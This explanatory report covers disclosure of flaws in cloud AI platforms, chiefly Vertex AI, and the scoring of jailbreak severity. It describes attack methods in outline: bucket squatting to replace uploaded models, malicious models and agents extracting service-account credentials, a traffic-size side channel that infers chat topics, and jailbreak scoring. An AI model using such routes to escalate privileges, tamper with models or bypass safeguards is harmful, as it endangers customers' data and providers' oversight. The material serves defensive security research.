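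Other findings on Vertex AI suggest that these consequences are realistic. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a way to gain extra privileges through custom code in a tuning pipeline. The group also used a malicious model in a test environment to reach the other models stored there and their adapter files, according to SC Media's *Google fixes 2 Vertex AI flaws that could lead to privilege escalation*. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describe a separate flaw, published in February 2026, that let an outsider without an account run code across tenant boundaries.

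### Whether to share findings with competitors

Venables argues that when a company fixes a vulnerability without sharing it, the same or similar ones are more likely to remain on other platforms. He adds that AI systems change quickly, so new weaknesses keep appearing while companies are still learning how to look for them. He therefore wants AI developers to treat sharing vulnerability research as normal, and warns that stigmatising the discovery of vulnerabilities helps only attackers.

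The other provider's flaws are good evidence for the first part of this argument. Google and the other provider had made similar mistakes in tuning, and the other provider learned of its own because Google looked for them. The pattern is plausibly general, since cloud providers all have to run customers' jobs close to valuable shared weights, and they use similar storage and account systems to do it. But this is a single example, and Google chose to publicise it. If its team had examined a competitor and found nothing, it would have had little reason to write about it.

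The case also supports private reporting more directly than it supports publication. A private report reaches only the providers the finder thought to test. Suppose ten other companies offer tuning and three of them have the flaw. A finder who tests one of the ten at random has a 30% chance of finding a flawed platform, and even then the other two flawed platforms go unreported. Publication can reach every provider, but it also reaches attackers.

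Publishing a flaw does not guarantee that other companies will act on it. In August 2024 the security company Aqua published research on Amazon cloud services that kept files in storage "buckets" with predictable names. An attacker who guessed a name could create the bucket first and receive or replace a customer's files. Google patched a similar bug in Vertex AI in February 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reported another in Google's software kit for Vertex AI that June. Venables is probably right that silence lets flaws survive, but someone at each company still has to read the published findings and check every product for the same mistake.

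A cloud provider has a competitive reason not to warn a rival about a flaw, because the warning gives away expensive research and helps the rival avoid an embarrassing breach. The provider may still benefit, since a serious theft at one company could make customers reluctant to upload data to any of them. Publishing the finding can also serve as advertising. Potential customers who read Venables's article learn that Google tested its platform thoroughly and that a large competitor had similar problems. Venables does not name the competitor, which gives it less reason to resent the report but leaves its customers unable to tell whether the flaws affected them.

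Publishing flaws in one's own platform is harder to justify commercially. If a company's staff find and fix a flaw before any outsider notices, nobody demands an explanation. A company that publishes ten such flaws may look less secure than one that never searched for any. Venables describes this stigma and addresses the whole industry because the stigma would diminish if most large providers published, though the first company to do so would still face it.

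Liability is a second reason. Customers who learn of an old flaw may ask whether anyone used it against them, and the provider might not have kept the logs needed to answer. The finder also takes a legal risk when it tests a competitor's service, because safe harbour usually covers only research within the vendor's published rules. Venables hopes that companies will be able to address security issues "without fear of reprisal", but he proposes only a change in attitudes and no legal protection.

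The most serious objection to publication is that attackers may copy the technique. With installed software, they can often work out a flaw by comparing the old version with the patched one, so withholding the explanation achieves less. But a cloud provider repairs its own servers and outsiders never see the changed code, so attackers have to find an undisclosed flaw by experiment. An article explaining how one company's tuning service failed could save them that work on every similar service.

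This justifies delaying publication, but it is a weak reason never to tell competitors. A finder can test the platforms most likely to share the design, report privately and publish after the repairs. It can also publish the design lesson without a working attack. For example, engineers at a small provider can follow advice to give each tuning job access to only one folder without knowing which command revealed the problem elsewhere.

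### Rules that companies set for themselves as finders

Some companies publish rules for reporting flaws they find in other companies' products. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that the company finds when it reviews the code of open-source and commercial software, by hand or with AI, and flaws that it notices while using other companies' software and systems. The second category would include a weakness in a cloud platform that OpenAI rents. The policy does not mention the behaviour of other developers' models. OpenAI's reports typically include the affected versions, the likely impact and steps to reproduce the flaw. This format suits a coding error better than a jailbreak that works in, say, 12 of 40 attempts.

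The provider reviews each report internally before sending it. A security engineer checks every report of a flaw found by an automated system, and a second engineer checks reports of flaws found by a colleague. This review matters more as AI produces more findings than people can easily examine. Google Cloud's security consultancy, Mandiant, obtained tens of thousands of findings when it used an AI system to search for vulnerabilities, according to SecurityBrief. Those reviews uncovered dozens of flaws in web extensions and open-source projects, with 12 CVE identifiers so far and about a dozen more flaws still in disclosure. These figures suggest how much sorting a finder might have to do before it contacts anyone, though they don't give an error rate, because some of the findings may concern private code or duplicate one another.

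OpenAI generally follows the vendor's own reporting procedure, as Google's team did. It prefers to report flaws through a security email address or GitHub's private reporting feature rather than a public bug tracker. It generally does not take part in bug bounty programmes, which may help it stay independent, since these programmes often pay only on condition of confidentiality. OpenAI reserves the right to use other channels.

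OpenAI's policy sets no fixed date for publishing a flaw. OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's explicit permission, but it may publish without it if there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw, if the vendor cannot be reached or does not respond, or if the vendor is unlikely to act or has not acted diligently. It may also publish over a serious disagreement about severity or patching, when the law requires it, or to protect itself, its users, third parties or the public interest. These exceptions leave the vendor without a firm promise of confidentiality, and OpenAI also reserves the right to depart from the policy altogether.

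OpenAI says it leaves its timeline open because it expects its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to fix properly. Project Zero and Anthropic expect similar growth in discoveries but are shortening their deadlines. They disagree with OpenAI about which will change faster, the time a good repair takes or the time before somebody else finds the flaw.

For a cloud AI platform, a fixed disclosure date with a possible extension seems more suitable than OpenAI's open timeline, provided that the vendor has to justify the extension with specific engineering work. Some flaws may need the extra time, since redesigning how a tuning service separates its tenants may take longer than correcting a line of code. Outsiders also cannot read the platform's code, so they would probably take longer to rediscover a flaw than they would in open-source software. The vendor can,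 however, install the finished repair everywhere without waiting for customers. The finder usually cannot see whether the repair is progressing, and without a deadline it has little leverage over a vendor that keeps postponing it.

Under its approach to coordinated disclosure, Microsoft asks finders to give a vendor a chance to diagnose the flaw and offer a tested fix or workaround before anyone publishes details. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, Microsoft wants the finder and vendor to cooperate on an early public warning. Microsoft's approach isn't based on a fixed number of days either, and it leaves more of the timing to the vendor than OpenAI's policy does. A slow but cooperative vendor could therefore keep a flaw confidential for a long time.

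When OpenAI finds a flaw in another company's product, it checks whether it uses the product itself and alerts the relevant internal teams. This is sensible, but it means that OpenAI can protect itself during the embargo while the vendor's other customers don't know about the flaw. OpenAI may also inform CERTs, CISA or similar bodies in other countries without the vendor's consent, and these can pass the information on. Governments can receive reports in other ways too. For example, Amazon reported to the US government on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

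Project Zero's trial of announcing its reports early, without technical details, gives companies that depend on the affected product a little more warning. Customers of a cloud platform could not install anything in response, but they could postpone uploading sensitive training data.

### When many services share the same weakness

Microsoft has had to notify several AI developers at once, including direct competitors. In June 2024 it published a post on Skeleton Key, a jailbreak that worked on models from several companies. Before publishing, it shared the findings with other AI providers through disclosure procedures and added protection to the models it manages on Azure. Unlike Venables, Microsoft named the models it had tested. Customers could therefore see which products to ask about, but not how far each developer had got with a fix.

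In November 2025 Microsoft published *Whisper Leak*, by its researchers Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or, about a weakness in the way many services deliver answers. A chatbot normally sends its answer in small pieces as the model produces them, so the user does not have to wait for the whole text. Encryption hides the words in each piece but not its approximate size or arrival time. Someone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider or another person on the same Wi-Fi network, can record these sizes and times. The researchers trained a classifier to use them to tell whether a conversation was about a chosen topic.

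This is a design flaw in the sense used earlier, because the encryption and the model both work as intended. The information leaks because the service sends the encrypted answer in pieces. Retraining the model would not be a sensible fix, since the serving software determines how the answer is sent.

McDonald and Bar Or tested 28 models from a range of developers, using 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and nearly 12,000 unrelated questions. The classifier separated the two groups very well for most models. The researchers also projected that, if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the chosen topic, an observer of many of these models could find 5% to 20% of those conversations without flagging any others by mistake.

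The projection is uncertain because a classifier that makes no mistakes on 12,000 unrelated questions could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 1 in 4,000, by the same calculation that gave 299 attempts for a rate of 1%. Among 10,000 conversations, that rate would produce two or three false alarms for each conversation on the topic, and the classifier would miss most conversations on the topic anyway. The test therefore shows that the services leak information about the topic, but not that an observer could reliably pick out one person among thousands. The leak was still worth fixing because an observer could combine it with other information or collect more data.

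Microsoft notified the affected vendors before publication. By the time it published, OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft itself had introduced protections. OpenAI added random text of varying length to each piece of the answer, which makes the piece's original size harder to infer. Microsoft did the same on Azure, and Mistral made a similar change. Microsoft tested the Azure version and concluded that the attack was no longer a practical risk there. But in the paper's more general evaluation of such measures, random padding, sending several pieces together and inserting dummy traffic each reduced the leak without removing it completely.

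Microsoft named four companies that had changed their services, but it did not publish a list of companies that had refused. The researchers had also tested models from Google and Amazon, among others, but a company's absence from the list of four does not show that it refused. Some services already sent several pieces of text together, which made the attack harder, and others may have been working on a change. Customers had no comparable information about the companies that Microsoft did not name.

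Microsoft partly made up for this by giving users advice they could follow without their provider's help. It suggested that they avoid sensitive subjects on untrusted networks, use a virtual private network, or choose a service that delivers its answer all at once. A finder can rarely offer such advice about a tuning pipeline, where customers who want to keep using the service have to rely on the provider to keep tenants separate.

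## How a cloud provider handles reports about its own AI platform

A researcher who finds a flaw in a cloud AI platform normally reports it to the provider's security team. The provider decides whether the report is in scope, how serious the flaw is, what to pay the researcher and how much to tell customers. Customers often can't check these decisions, because only the provider can see the platform's internal systems.

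### Intake, triage and payment

Google receives reports through its Bug Hunters website and pays for many of them through vulnerability reward programmes for different groups of products. Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* cover, in principle, any Google Cloud product or web service that handles reasonably sensitive user data, so flaws in Vertex AI go to that programme. Flaws in Google Workspace, the company's office software, go to a separate one. In 2025 Google added a programme for its AI products. Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, two of its security engineering managers, acknowledged that until then "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

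Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* includes a rare timeline of Google's triage. On Thursday, 5 March 2026, Unit 42 reported a flaw in how customers upload models to Vertex AI. Google gave the report top priority the following Monday. On Tuesday it confirmed the vulnerability, assigned it the highest severity and passed it to the product team. That was within the two to three business days that CISA suggests for just acknowledging a report. But this was a severe flaw reported by a well-known security company, and an unknown researcher with a less serious finding may wait longer.

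The cloud programme paid out $3,574,399 in a year, according to *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (Brackett, 2026), a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Google had paid just over $430,000 in rewards for flaws in its AI products by the time it started the AI programme, about two years after it first offered such rewards. The new programme's top reward is $20,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, and bonuses can raise it to $30,000.

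Most reports do not lead to a repair. In the first year that Google offered rewards for reports about generative AI, it received over 140, and about one in six (roughly 23) led a product team to change something, according to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. The rate was similar across Google's other reward programmes.

Microsoft handles reports through its Security Response Center. In May 2024 it fixed several flaws in Azure Machine Learning, its platform for training and running models, after reports from the security company Wiz and others. It published an account of the flaws on 17 June, 39 days after the repair (Microsoft, 2024). Microsoft also pays for reports of some AI flaws, and in 2023 its rewards ranged from $2,000 to $15,000, according to TechRepublic's *Google Offers Bug Bounties for Generative AI Security Vulnerabilities*. Amazon accepts reports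 about its cloud services by email and through a disclosure programme on HackerOne, a commercial platform for vulnerability reports. It also publishes security bulletins.

### Model behaviour that Google does not pay for

Google's AI reward programme excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues (cases where a model does not behave as its developer intended), but Google still encourages researchers to report them. According to SecurityWeek, Google says it excludes these problems because it does not consider a reward programme the right way to deal with them.

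That view has practical grounds. A reward programme works best when an engineer can reproduce a bug, fix it and close the case, but a jailbreak may work only some of the time, and one round of retraining may stop hundreds of different prompts at once. If Google paid for each successful prompt, a finder could reword the same jailbreak fifty times and claim fifty rewards. Google could avoid this by paying for new methods instead of individual prompts. Some model developers run separate programmes that reward jailbreaks.

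The boundary is least clear for prompt injection, which may only make an assistant write something offensive but may also expose private data, as in the GitLab flaw. Finders therefore do better to start their reports with the harm to data or accounts than with the technique.

### CVEs for flaws that customers cannot patch

Cloud providers used to disclose a flaw in their services only if customers had to do something about it. Microsoft abandoned this practice on 27 June 2024, when Lisa Olson, a manager in its security team, committed the company in *Toward greater transparency* to issuing a CVE for every critical vulnerability in its cloud services, whether or not customers need to act. She argued that publication helps Microsoft and its partners learn from past flaws. She also noted that, under the new CVE rules, the potential for significant harm is reason enough to assign a CVE.

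Olson expected some customers to find these entries a nuisance, so Microsoft added a column to its online vulnerability list to show whether customers must act. It also marks the CVE records of such flaws with the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". Google Cloud made the same commitment for critical flaws later in 2024 and adopted the same tag, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. Brackett names only Microsoft and Google as making this commitment in 2024, so it is unclear what Amazon does in practice.

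Microsoft followed its policy in May 2025, when it published several cloud flaws and said it had already fully mitigated them, according to TechBriefly's *Microsoft confirms critical cloud vulnerabilities no action needed* (2025). Google now goes somewhat further than it promised. Between 29 June and 28 October 2026, Google Cloud published ten bulletins on flaws in its own services that required nothing from customers. All ten had CVE identifiers, although Google rated only six of the flaws critical and the other four high. The practice isn't uniform. The summaries listed no identifier for a critical flaw in a tool for managing computing clusters on several clouds or for a medium flaw in a service for connecting code repositories.

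Eight of these ten bulletins give the date of the patch, and Google published those eight 47 to 267 days later, with a median of 91 days. A delay of a few weeks may be useful if Google needs to check related services for the same mistake. The longest delay, almost nine months, is harder to justify, especially since the flaw let an attacker take over a customer's project. During these delays, customers were safe from new attacks but did not know to look for earlier ones.

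### Flaws in Vertex AI and their remedies

Vertex AI has had several serious flaws that Google remedied in different ways. Two of them involved bucket squatting, a weakness Aqua had already found on Amazon's cloud, in which an outsider guesses a storage bucket's name and creates the bucket first. This works on Google Cloud because no two buckets there can have the same name.

CVE-2026-2473 was a flaw of this kind in Vertex AI Experiments, a feature for recording and comparing training runs. An outsider could use it to run code in another tenant's environment, steal models or poison them. Google reserved the identifier on 13 February 2026 and published it a week later, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-2473 (GCVE-0-2026-2473)* (2026). Google Cloud told customers in the accompanying bulletin, GCP-2026-012, that they did not need to do anything. It did not name the finder or give the date of the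 report. Google scored the flaw 7.7 out of 10, which is high, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-2473 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database.

The advice to do nothing is slightly puzzling because the bulletin ties the repair to version 1.133.0, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-2473* (2026) lists the flaw under the Python software kit that customers download to work with Vertex AI. Google may also have changed its own servers to protect older versions of the kit, but the bulletin does not explain this. On the same day, Google published another flaw in the kit, CVE-2026-2472. Its description also contains the words "Exclusively-Hosted-Service", yet customers had to install version 1.131.0 or later to get the fix. A cautious customer should therefore update the kit even when a bulletin requires no action.

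Unit 42's upload flaw was in the same kit. Before a model can run on Vertex AI, the kit copies the model's files to a temporary bucket. If the customer did not specify a bucket, the kit built a name from the data centre's region and the customer's project ID, which is often public. It checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it. An outsider who had already created the bucket would receive the customer's model and have about two and a half seconds to replace it before Vertex AI read the file.

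The replacement model could give wrong answers, and if its format allowed executable code, that code ran inside Google's serving system once the customer deployed the model. In Unit 42's test, this code obtained a credential that gave access to other models in the same Google-managed project, including a complete one with its trained weights. It also revealed the names of the customer's database tables and who had access to them. The attack worked only if the customer had not specified a bucket and did not yet have a default bucket in that region, which is common in new projects.

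Google repaired the flaw in two steps. On 31 March 2026, 26 days after the report, version 1.144.0 added 122 random bits to the bucket name so that outsiders could no longer guess it. Version 1.148.0, released on 15 April, added the missing ownership check, which protects customers even if the name leaks. When Unit 42 published its findings in June, it had seen no attacks that used the flaw.

Google could not complete this repair alone, because the faulty code was on customers' machines. The Hacker News advises customers to check notebooks, automated build jobs and training pipelines as well as production systems, since each may have its own copy of the kit. Customers should also specify a bucket they control. Unit 42 tested only versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0, so customers have no reason to assume older versions are safe.

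The upload flaw had no CVE when Unit 42 published it, and Google's Vertex AI bulletins still did not mention it in late October. This is hard to reconcile with Google's own policy, because Google had given the flaw its highest severity and customers had to install a fix, which was a reason to issue a CVE even before 2024. The omission has already caused confusion. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-2473* describes the upload flaw under the earlier flaw's identifier. Readers who look up that identifier will see that Google fixed the problem in version 1.133.0 and may conclude that version 1.140.0 is safe, when it has the upload flaw.

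The third case concerns the permissions of AI agents on Vertex AI, which run under a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages. In Unit 42's *Double Agents*, researchers deployed a malicious agent in a test project and extracted this account's credentials. By default, the account could read every storage bucket in the customer's project. It could also download Google software that ordinary customers cannot see. Altering that software would have endangered other tenants, but Google assured Unit 42 that the account could not do so.

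OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026) dates Unit 42's report to 31 March 2026. Google responded mainly by documenting more clearly how Vertex AI uses the accounts that give agents their permissions. It also recommended that customers replace the default account with one of their own that has only the permissions the agent needs. Google has since changed how customers deploy agents, so Unit 42's demonstration may no longer work. Unit 42 mentions no CVE, and Google's bulletins do not list one.

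Better documentation does little to fix broad default permissions. It helps customers who read it and have the staff to set up an account with narrower permissions, but everyone else keeps the original risk. The CVE rules tell CNAs to treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, so there is a reasonable case for assigning a CVE identifier here. Google could fairly answer that the agent needs some access to storage and that an attacker must first get malicious code into the agent, but the default lets the agent read every bucket even when it needs only one.

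Other researchers had already found similar problems. In January 2026, *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) described default settings in two parts of Vertex AI that let users with few permissions take over more powerful service agents. The privilege flaw in Unit 42's *ModeLeak* (2024) also depended on a service agent. Anyone allowed to create a custom tuning job could use the job's account to read, change and delete all the storage in the project. Google fixed that flaw, but its Vertex AI bulletins have no entry for it.

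The provider can also be at fault when the model belongs to someone else. On 23 September 2025, Google discovered that Vertex AI had sent some answers from other developers' models, including Claude, to the wrong recipients. Some of Google's internal servers had mishandled one type of web request, so the answer to one request arrived as the answer to the next. Anthropic could not have fixed this by changing its model. Google's Gemini models were unaffected. Google Cloud fixed the Claude service by 26 September and all others by 28 September, then published a bulletin on 21 October and linked it to CVE-2025-11915 the next day.

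| Flaw | Reported or discovered | Remedy | Published | CVE | Left to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket names in Vertex AI Experiments | Date not public | Google's fix, tied to version 1.133.0 | 20 February 2026 | CVE-2026-2473 | Officially nothing; updating the kit is prudent |
| Model upload | 5 March 2026 | Updates on 31 March and 15 April 2026 | June 2026 | None listed | Update every copy of the kit and specify a bucket |
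| Agents' default permissions | Date not public | Revised documentation and advice | 31 March 2026 | None listed | Create and assign a narrower account |
| Misrouted answers | 23 September 2025 | Google's fix, 26 to 28 September 2025 | 21 October 2025 | CVE-2025-11915 | Nothing to install |

### Finding out whether past jobs and models were affected

A customer who has applied every remedy still does not know whether an attacker used the flaw earlier. Google's *Escaping the Doom Loop* commits the company to disclosing publicly when it has evidence that attackers exploited a vulnerability in any of its products. If Google keeps this promise, silence means it has no such evidence. Google Cloud sometimes states explicitly that it has found no evidence of exploitation, as it did in September 2025 when it reported several flaws in its Looker data tools. The bulletin on CVE-2026-2473 contains no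 such statement.

Customers can investigate an uploaded model themselves, starting with which version of the kit made the upload and whether it named a bucket. If the upload used the default name, they can look for that bucket in their own project. If the bucket isn't there, an outsider may own it, or a colleague may have deleted it. Customers can also export the registered model and compare it with the file their training produced. In Unit 42's demonstration, the replacement file was almost five times the size of the original. An attacker could make the sizes match, so it is better to compare cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change whenever the file does.

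A tuned language model is harder to check. When Unit 42 did the research for *ModeLeak*, Vertex AI did not let customers export one, and customers without the file have nothing to compare. They can rerun their tests, but the tests would probably miss a hidden trigger. If customers have good reason to suspect tampering, the safest course is to check the training data and tune the model again on the repaired platform.

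When the flaw gave an account too many permissions, a customer can search the access logs for files that the service agent read for no reason connected to its task. This works only if the customer had turned on detailed logging and kept the records. Each of the eight dated bulletins appeared at least 47 days after the patch, so a company that deletes its logs after 30 days would by then have had none left from before the patch.

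Customers had the least information for investigating the misrouted answers. The bulletin gives the date Google discovered the fault but not the date it began, and it describes the number of misrouted answers only as limited. A customer who stored every answer could look for ones that did not fit the question. That would reveal answers meant for other people, but not who had received the customer's own answers.

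### Separate programmes and shared flaws

Brackett criticises the system behind these cases more than any one provider. The large cloud companies run their reward programmes voluntarily, with different scopes and payments, and have no duty to publish the results. The programmes are also separate, so when a researcher finds a type of flaw on one cloud, nobody systematically checks the others for it. Brackett argues that they may well have it too, because independently developed services often rely on the same open-source components or similar designs.

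She also objects that providers rate the severity of their own flaws. A promise to publish critical flaws means little if the provider decides which are critical, and public data on cloud security will then be skewed. In the United States, CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, which had 1,551 entries in March 2026. A flaw without a CVE cannot be included, so the agency loses its usual way of warning the public about attacks on that flaw.

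Bucket squatting supports much of her argument. At least three flaws of this type became public in Google's AI services in 2026, well over a year after Aqua published the technique. The third was in Vertex AI Search for Commerce, a product search service for online shops. Google fixed it on its own servers by 27 April, according to vuln.today.

But the same case suggests that sharing between companies would not be enough. Google published the Experiments flaw on 20 February, and Unit 42 reported the upload flaw, in the same software kit, 13 days later. Unit 42 had found it by having a language model search the code for specific patterns, which Google could also have done. Either Google had not finished the CISA-recommended search for similar mistakes, or its search missed the upload function.

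Microsoft and Google had accepted part of the criticism before Brackett published it. Their CVE commitments make more cloud flaws public, and Venables had urged AI companies to share their vulnerability research. Each provider still decides what to publish and when. Google's median delay was 91 days, so a competitor that relied on its bulletins would typically learn of a flaw three months after Google had repaired its own service.

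Volunteers have tried to fill the gap. Wiz backs a public database of known cloud flaws, and an industry group has drafted a common format for security notices. Neither can compel a provider to take part. Brackett wants the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the US president, to lead a government-backed system for sharing vulnerability data, with priority for flaws that several large clouds have in common. Sharing only repaired flaws would carry little risk of helping attackers, but it would warn other providers late. Timely warnings would require sharing unrepaired flaws too, and a single leak would then expose weaknesses in several clouds at once.

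## Rating how serious a model flaw is

A vendor that can't fix every reported flaw at once usually starts with the most severe. The severity rating can also determine how long the embargo lasts, as in Anthropic's rules for 2027, and whether a cloud flaw gets a CVE, which Microsoft and Google have committed to issuing for critical ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says a shared standard for rating jailbreaks would help developers launch highly capable models more safely and describe risks consistently to governments and industry partners.

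### Where CVSS works and where it fails

CVSS suits most flaws in an AI platform. With the Vertex AI Experiments flaw, for example, it is clear who could attack and what they could steal or alter, so two people who know the platform should give it similar scores.

A jailbreak is much harder to score, because it usually breaks no access control and leaves the provider's data and service unharmed. If the scorer rates every type of harm as "none", the CVSS score is 0, however dangerous the model's output was. Version 4.0 also counts harm to other systems, but the scorer would have to guess which system someone might use the output to attack.

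The scorer could instead treat the safeguards as a security control and count any bypass as a loss of integrity. Most jailbreaks would then get similar scores, because they work over the internet, from an ordinary account and without a victim's help. A prompt that produces an offensive joke could score about the same as one that produces a working cyberattack.

CVSS also has no good way to record a success rate. Version 4.0 lets the scorer note only whether an attack may need repeated attempts, so a jailbreak that works one time in three gets the same answer as one that works one time in 3,000.

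Even for ordinary software, CVSS is a poor guide to what needs fixing first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) cites research finding that choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA has since replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal agencies with SSVC. Some security teams add the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will use a given CVE in the next 30 days. Outsiders would struggle to build an equivalent for jailbreaks, because most jailbreaks have no CVE and the best evidence of how often people use them is in the developers' logs.

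### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic outlined the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) on 30 June 2026, after Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 led to US restrictions on the model. It published a fuller draft a few days later, and is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

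The level depends on four scores. One of them, capability gain, measures how far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, such as vulnerability scanners, public attack software and comparable models. The highest score, 4, is for output that is expert-level or greatly speeds up an expert's work, and that would have severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if the model mixes good answers with bad ones and the attacker needs expertise to tell them apart.

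Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack a technique works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.

Ease of weaponization is how little effort and prompting skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack. In Anthropic's June outline, a jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that takes skilled prompting and many retries scores low. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, describes the criterion more concretely, as whether someone could build the technique into a tool that works consistently. Hacking expertise counts under capability gain, so a jailbreak can score high on one axis and low on the other.

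Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0. The score falls in between if a standard red-team effort would find the technique, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

If capability gain is zero, the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise the graders add the four scores and use the total to look up a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. They might raise it if one of the model's answers is dangerous enough on its own, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They might also raise it if the developer can't quickly block the technique, or if the technique is more dangerous when combined with another unfixed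 finding.

### Scoring a hypothetical jailbreak

Suppose two specialists spend three months developing a technique that gets a model to search for software vulnerabilities despite safeguards meant to prevent this. The technique works in 12 of 40 new conversations, and they tell only the developer.

The graders first score capability gain. They give the same code to a standard scanner and several public models, none of which finds the vulnerabilities that the jailbroken model found, so the score is above zero. But four out of five vulnerabilities that the jailbroken model reports do not exist, and an attacker would need expertise to identify the real ones, which counts against a top score. The technique works on three types of vulnerability, so the breadth score is also above zero.

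Ease of weaponization is harder to judge. At a success rate of 30%, an attacker has a 51% chance of at least one success in two attempts and a 97% chance in ten. A script could repeat the attempts with little human effort if it could detect a success, so a middling success rate does not guarantee a low score. Discoverability is 0, because the technique took months of specialist work and the finders have kept it confidential.

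The graders add these scores to get the level. Later events can change it even if the model stays the same.

| Axis | When reported | If the technique appears online | If public tools later match the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Above 0 | Unchanged | 0, so scoring stops |
| Breadth | Above 0 | Unchanged | Not needed |
| Ease of weaponization | Depends partly on whether a script can do the retries | Unchanged | Not needed |
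| Discoverability | 0 | Full score | Not needed |
| Level | Set by the sum | The same or higher | CJS-0 |

Anthropic illustrates the last column with Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability in a widely used Java logging library, which became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when (by assumption) no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the finding is CJS-0, because the vulnerability is well known and every scanner detects it, so attackers have other ways to get the same result. The rule that graders may not lower a level therefore applies only within one assessment, and a later assessment can assign a lower level.

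Anthropic's other examples include a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, rated CJS-4, and a basic database attack of the kind found in common tutorials, rated CJS-0.

Under coordinated disclosure, finders report a jailbreak privately, which gives it a lower score on the discoverability axis than if they had posted it online. A developer that schedules repairs by CJS level may therefore treat the report as less urgent. To avoid this, the developer can also work out the level the jailbreak would have if the technique leaked, and schedule the repair by that level.

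### Other scales for AI flaws

Microsoft publishes its own severity classification for AI systems, which covers attacks that manipulate a model's answers, manipulate the model during training, or infer confidential information such as training data. The rating depends mainly on the security consequences for other people. A prompt injection that lets an attacker take another user's data without any action by that user is critical, but a jailbreak whose answer only the attacker sees rates very low. The classification would therefore suit the GitLab flaw, which exposed private issues, better than a jailbreak that helps someone write malware.

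0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula

score = 10 × (0.25 *BV* + 0.15 *BM* + 0.3 *RT* + 0.3 *FD*),

where *BV* and *BM* measure how many vendors and models the technique affects, *RT* how easily it adapts to other subjects, and *FD* how much prohibited content it produces. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1. A fully adaptable technique that produces complete harmful instructions but affects few products, with *BV* = 0.2 and *BM* = 0.1, scores 6.65. One that is equally adaptable and works on every product, but produces only a fifth of the prohibited content, scores 7.6.

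CJS doesn't score the number of affected companies, because its breadth score counts an attacker's tasks and targets. A jailbreak that works on ten developers' models can get the same CJS level as one that works on a single model, even though many more vendors have to fix it. 0DIN's formula has no term for what attackers could already do without the model. A disclosure report is more useful if it covers both points, whichever scale the vendor uses.

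The 0DIN score also covers different subjects from CJS. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes tests whose subjects include illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations. The tests rate the model's output from 0 to 100, and 0DIN accepts a jailbreak for a bounty if it scores 70 or above. Automated tests like these are quick and consistent, but they cannot establish that instructions containing the expected details would work in practice.

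OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, is developing a broader scale, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, to cover data poisoning, model manipulation and misaligned agents as well as jailbreaks. The scale was at version 0.8 in mid-2026. It initially focuses on agents and incorporates SSVC's decision method. Resilient Cyber calls OWASP the most natural home for a common jailbreak scale, though its author is a founding member of the OWASP project and acknowledges the bias.

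Resilient Cyber also criticises CJS for leaving out how customers deploy a model. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous against a model that can change a company's servers than against a customer-service chatbot, but CJS gives it the same level in both cases. Customers would have to adjust the level for their own systems, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, since few did so with CVSS. A cloud provider could help by telling customers which connected tools and permissions make a jailbreak more dangerous.

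### What a moving baseline leaves out

Measuring capability gain against existing tools lets developers focus on jailbreaks that give attackers something new, and avoids alarm over a new prompt when any search engine would provide the same help. But a CJS level means little without the date of the assessment and a list of the tools the graders used for comparison. Developers also have to repeat assessments as other models improve, whereas a CVSS base score usually stays the same after publication.

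The baseline also causes a problem when several developers' models share a weakness. Suppose the same jailbreak gets equally dangerous help from two companies' models. Each company could argue that its own model adds nothing because attackers can use the other one, and both would rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Graders could avoid this by excluding from the baseline any capability that attackers can reach only through the same unrepaired jailbreak. Models with weak safeguards are a harder problem, because once one company releases a capable model that refuses very little, jailbreaks of every developer's models get lower severity ratings.

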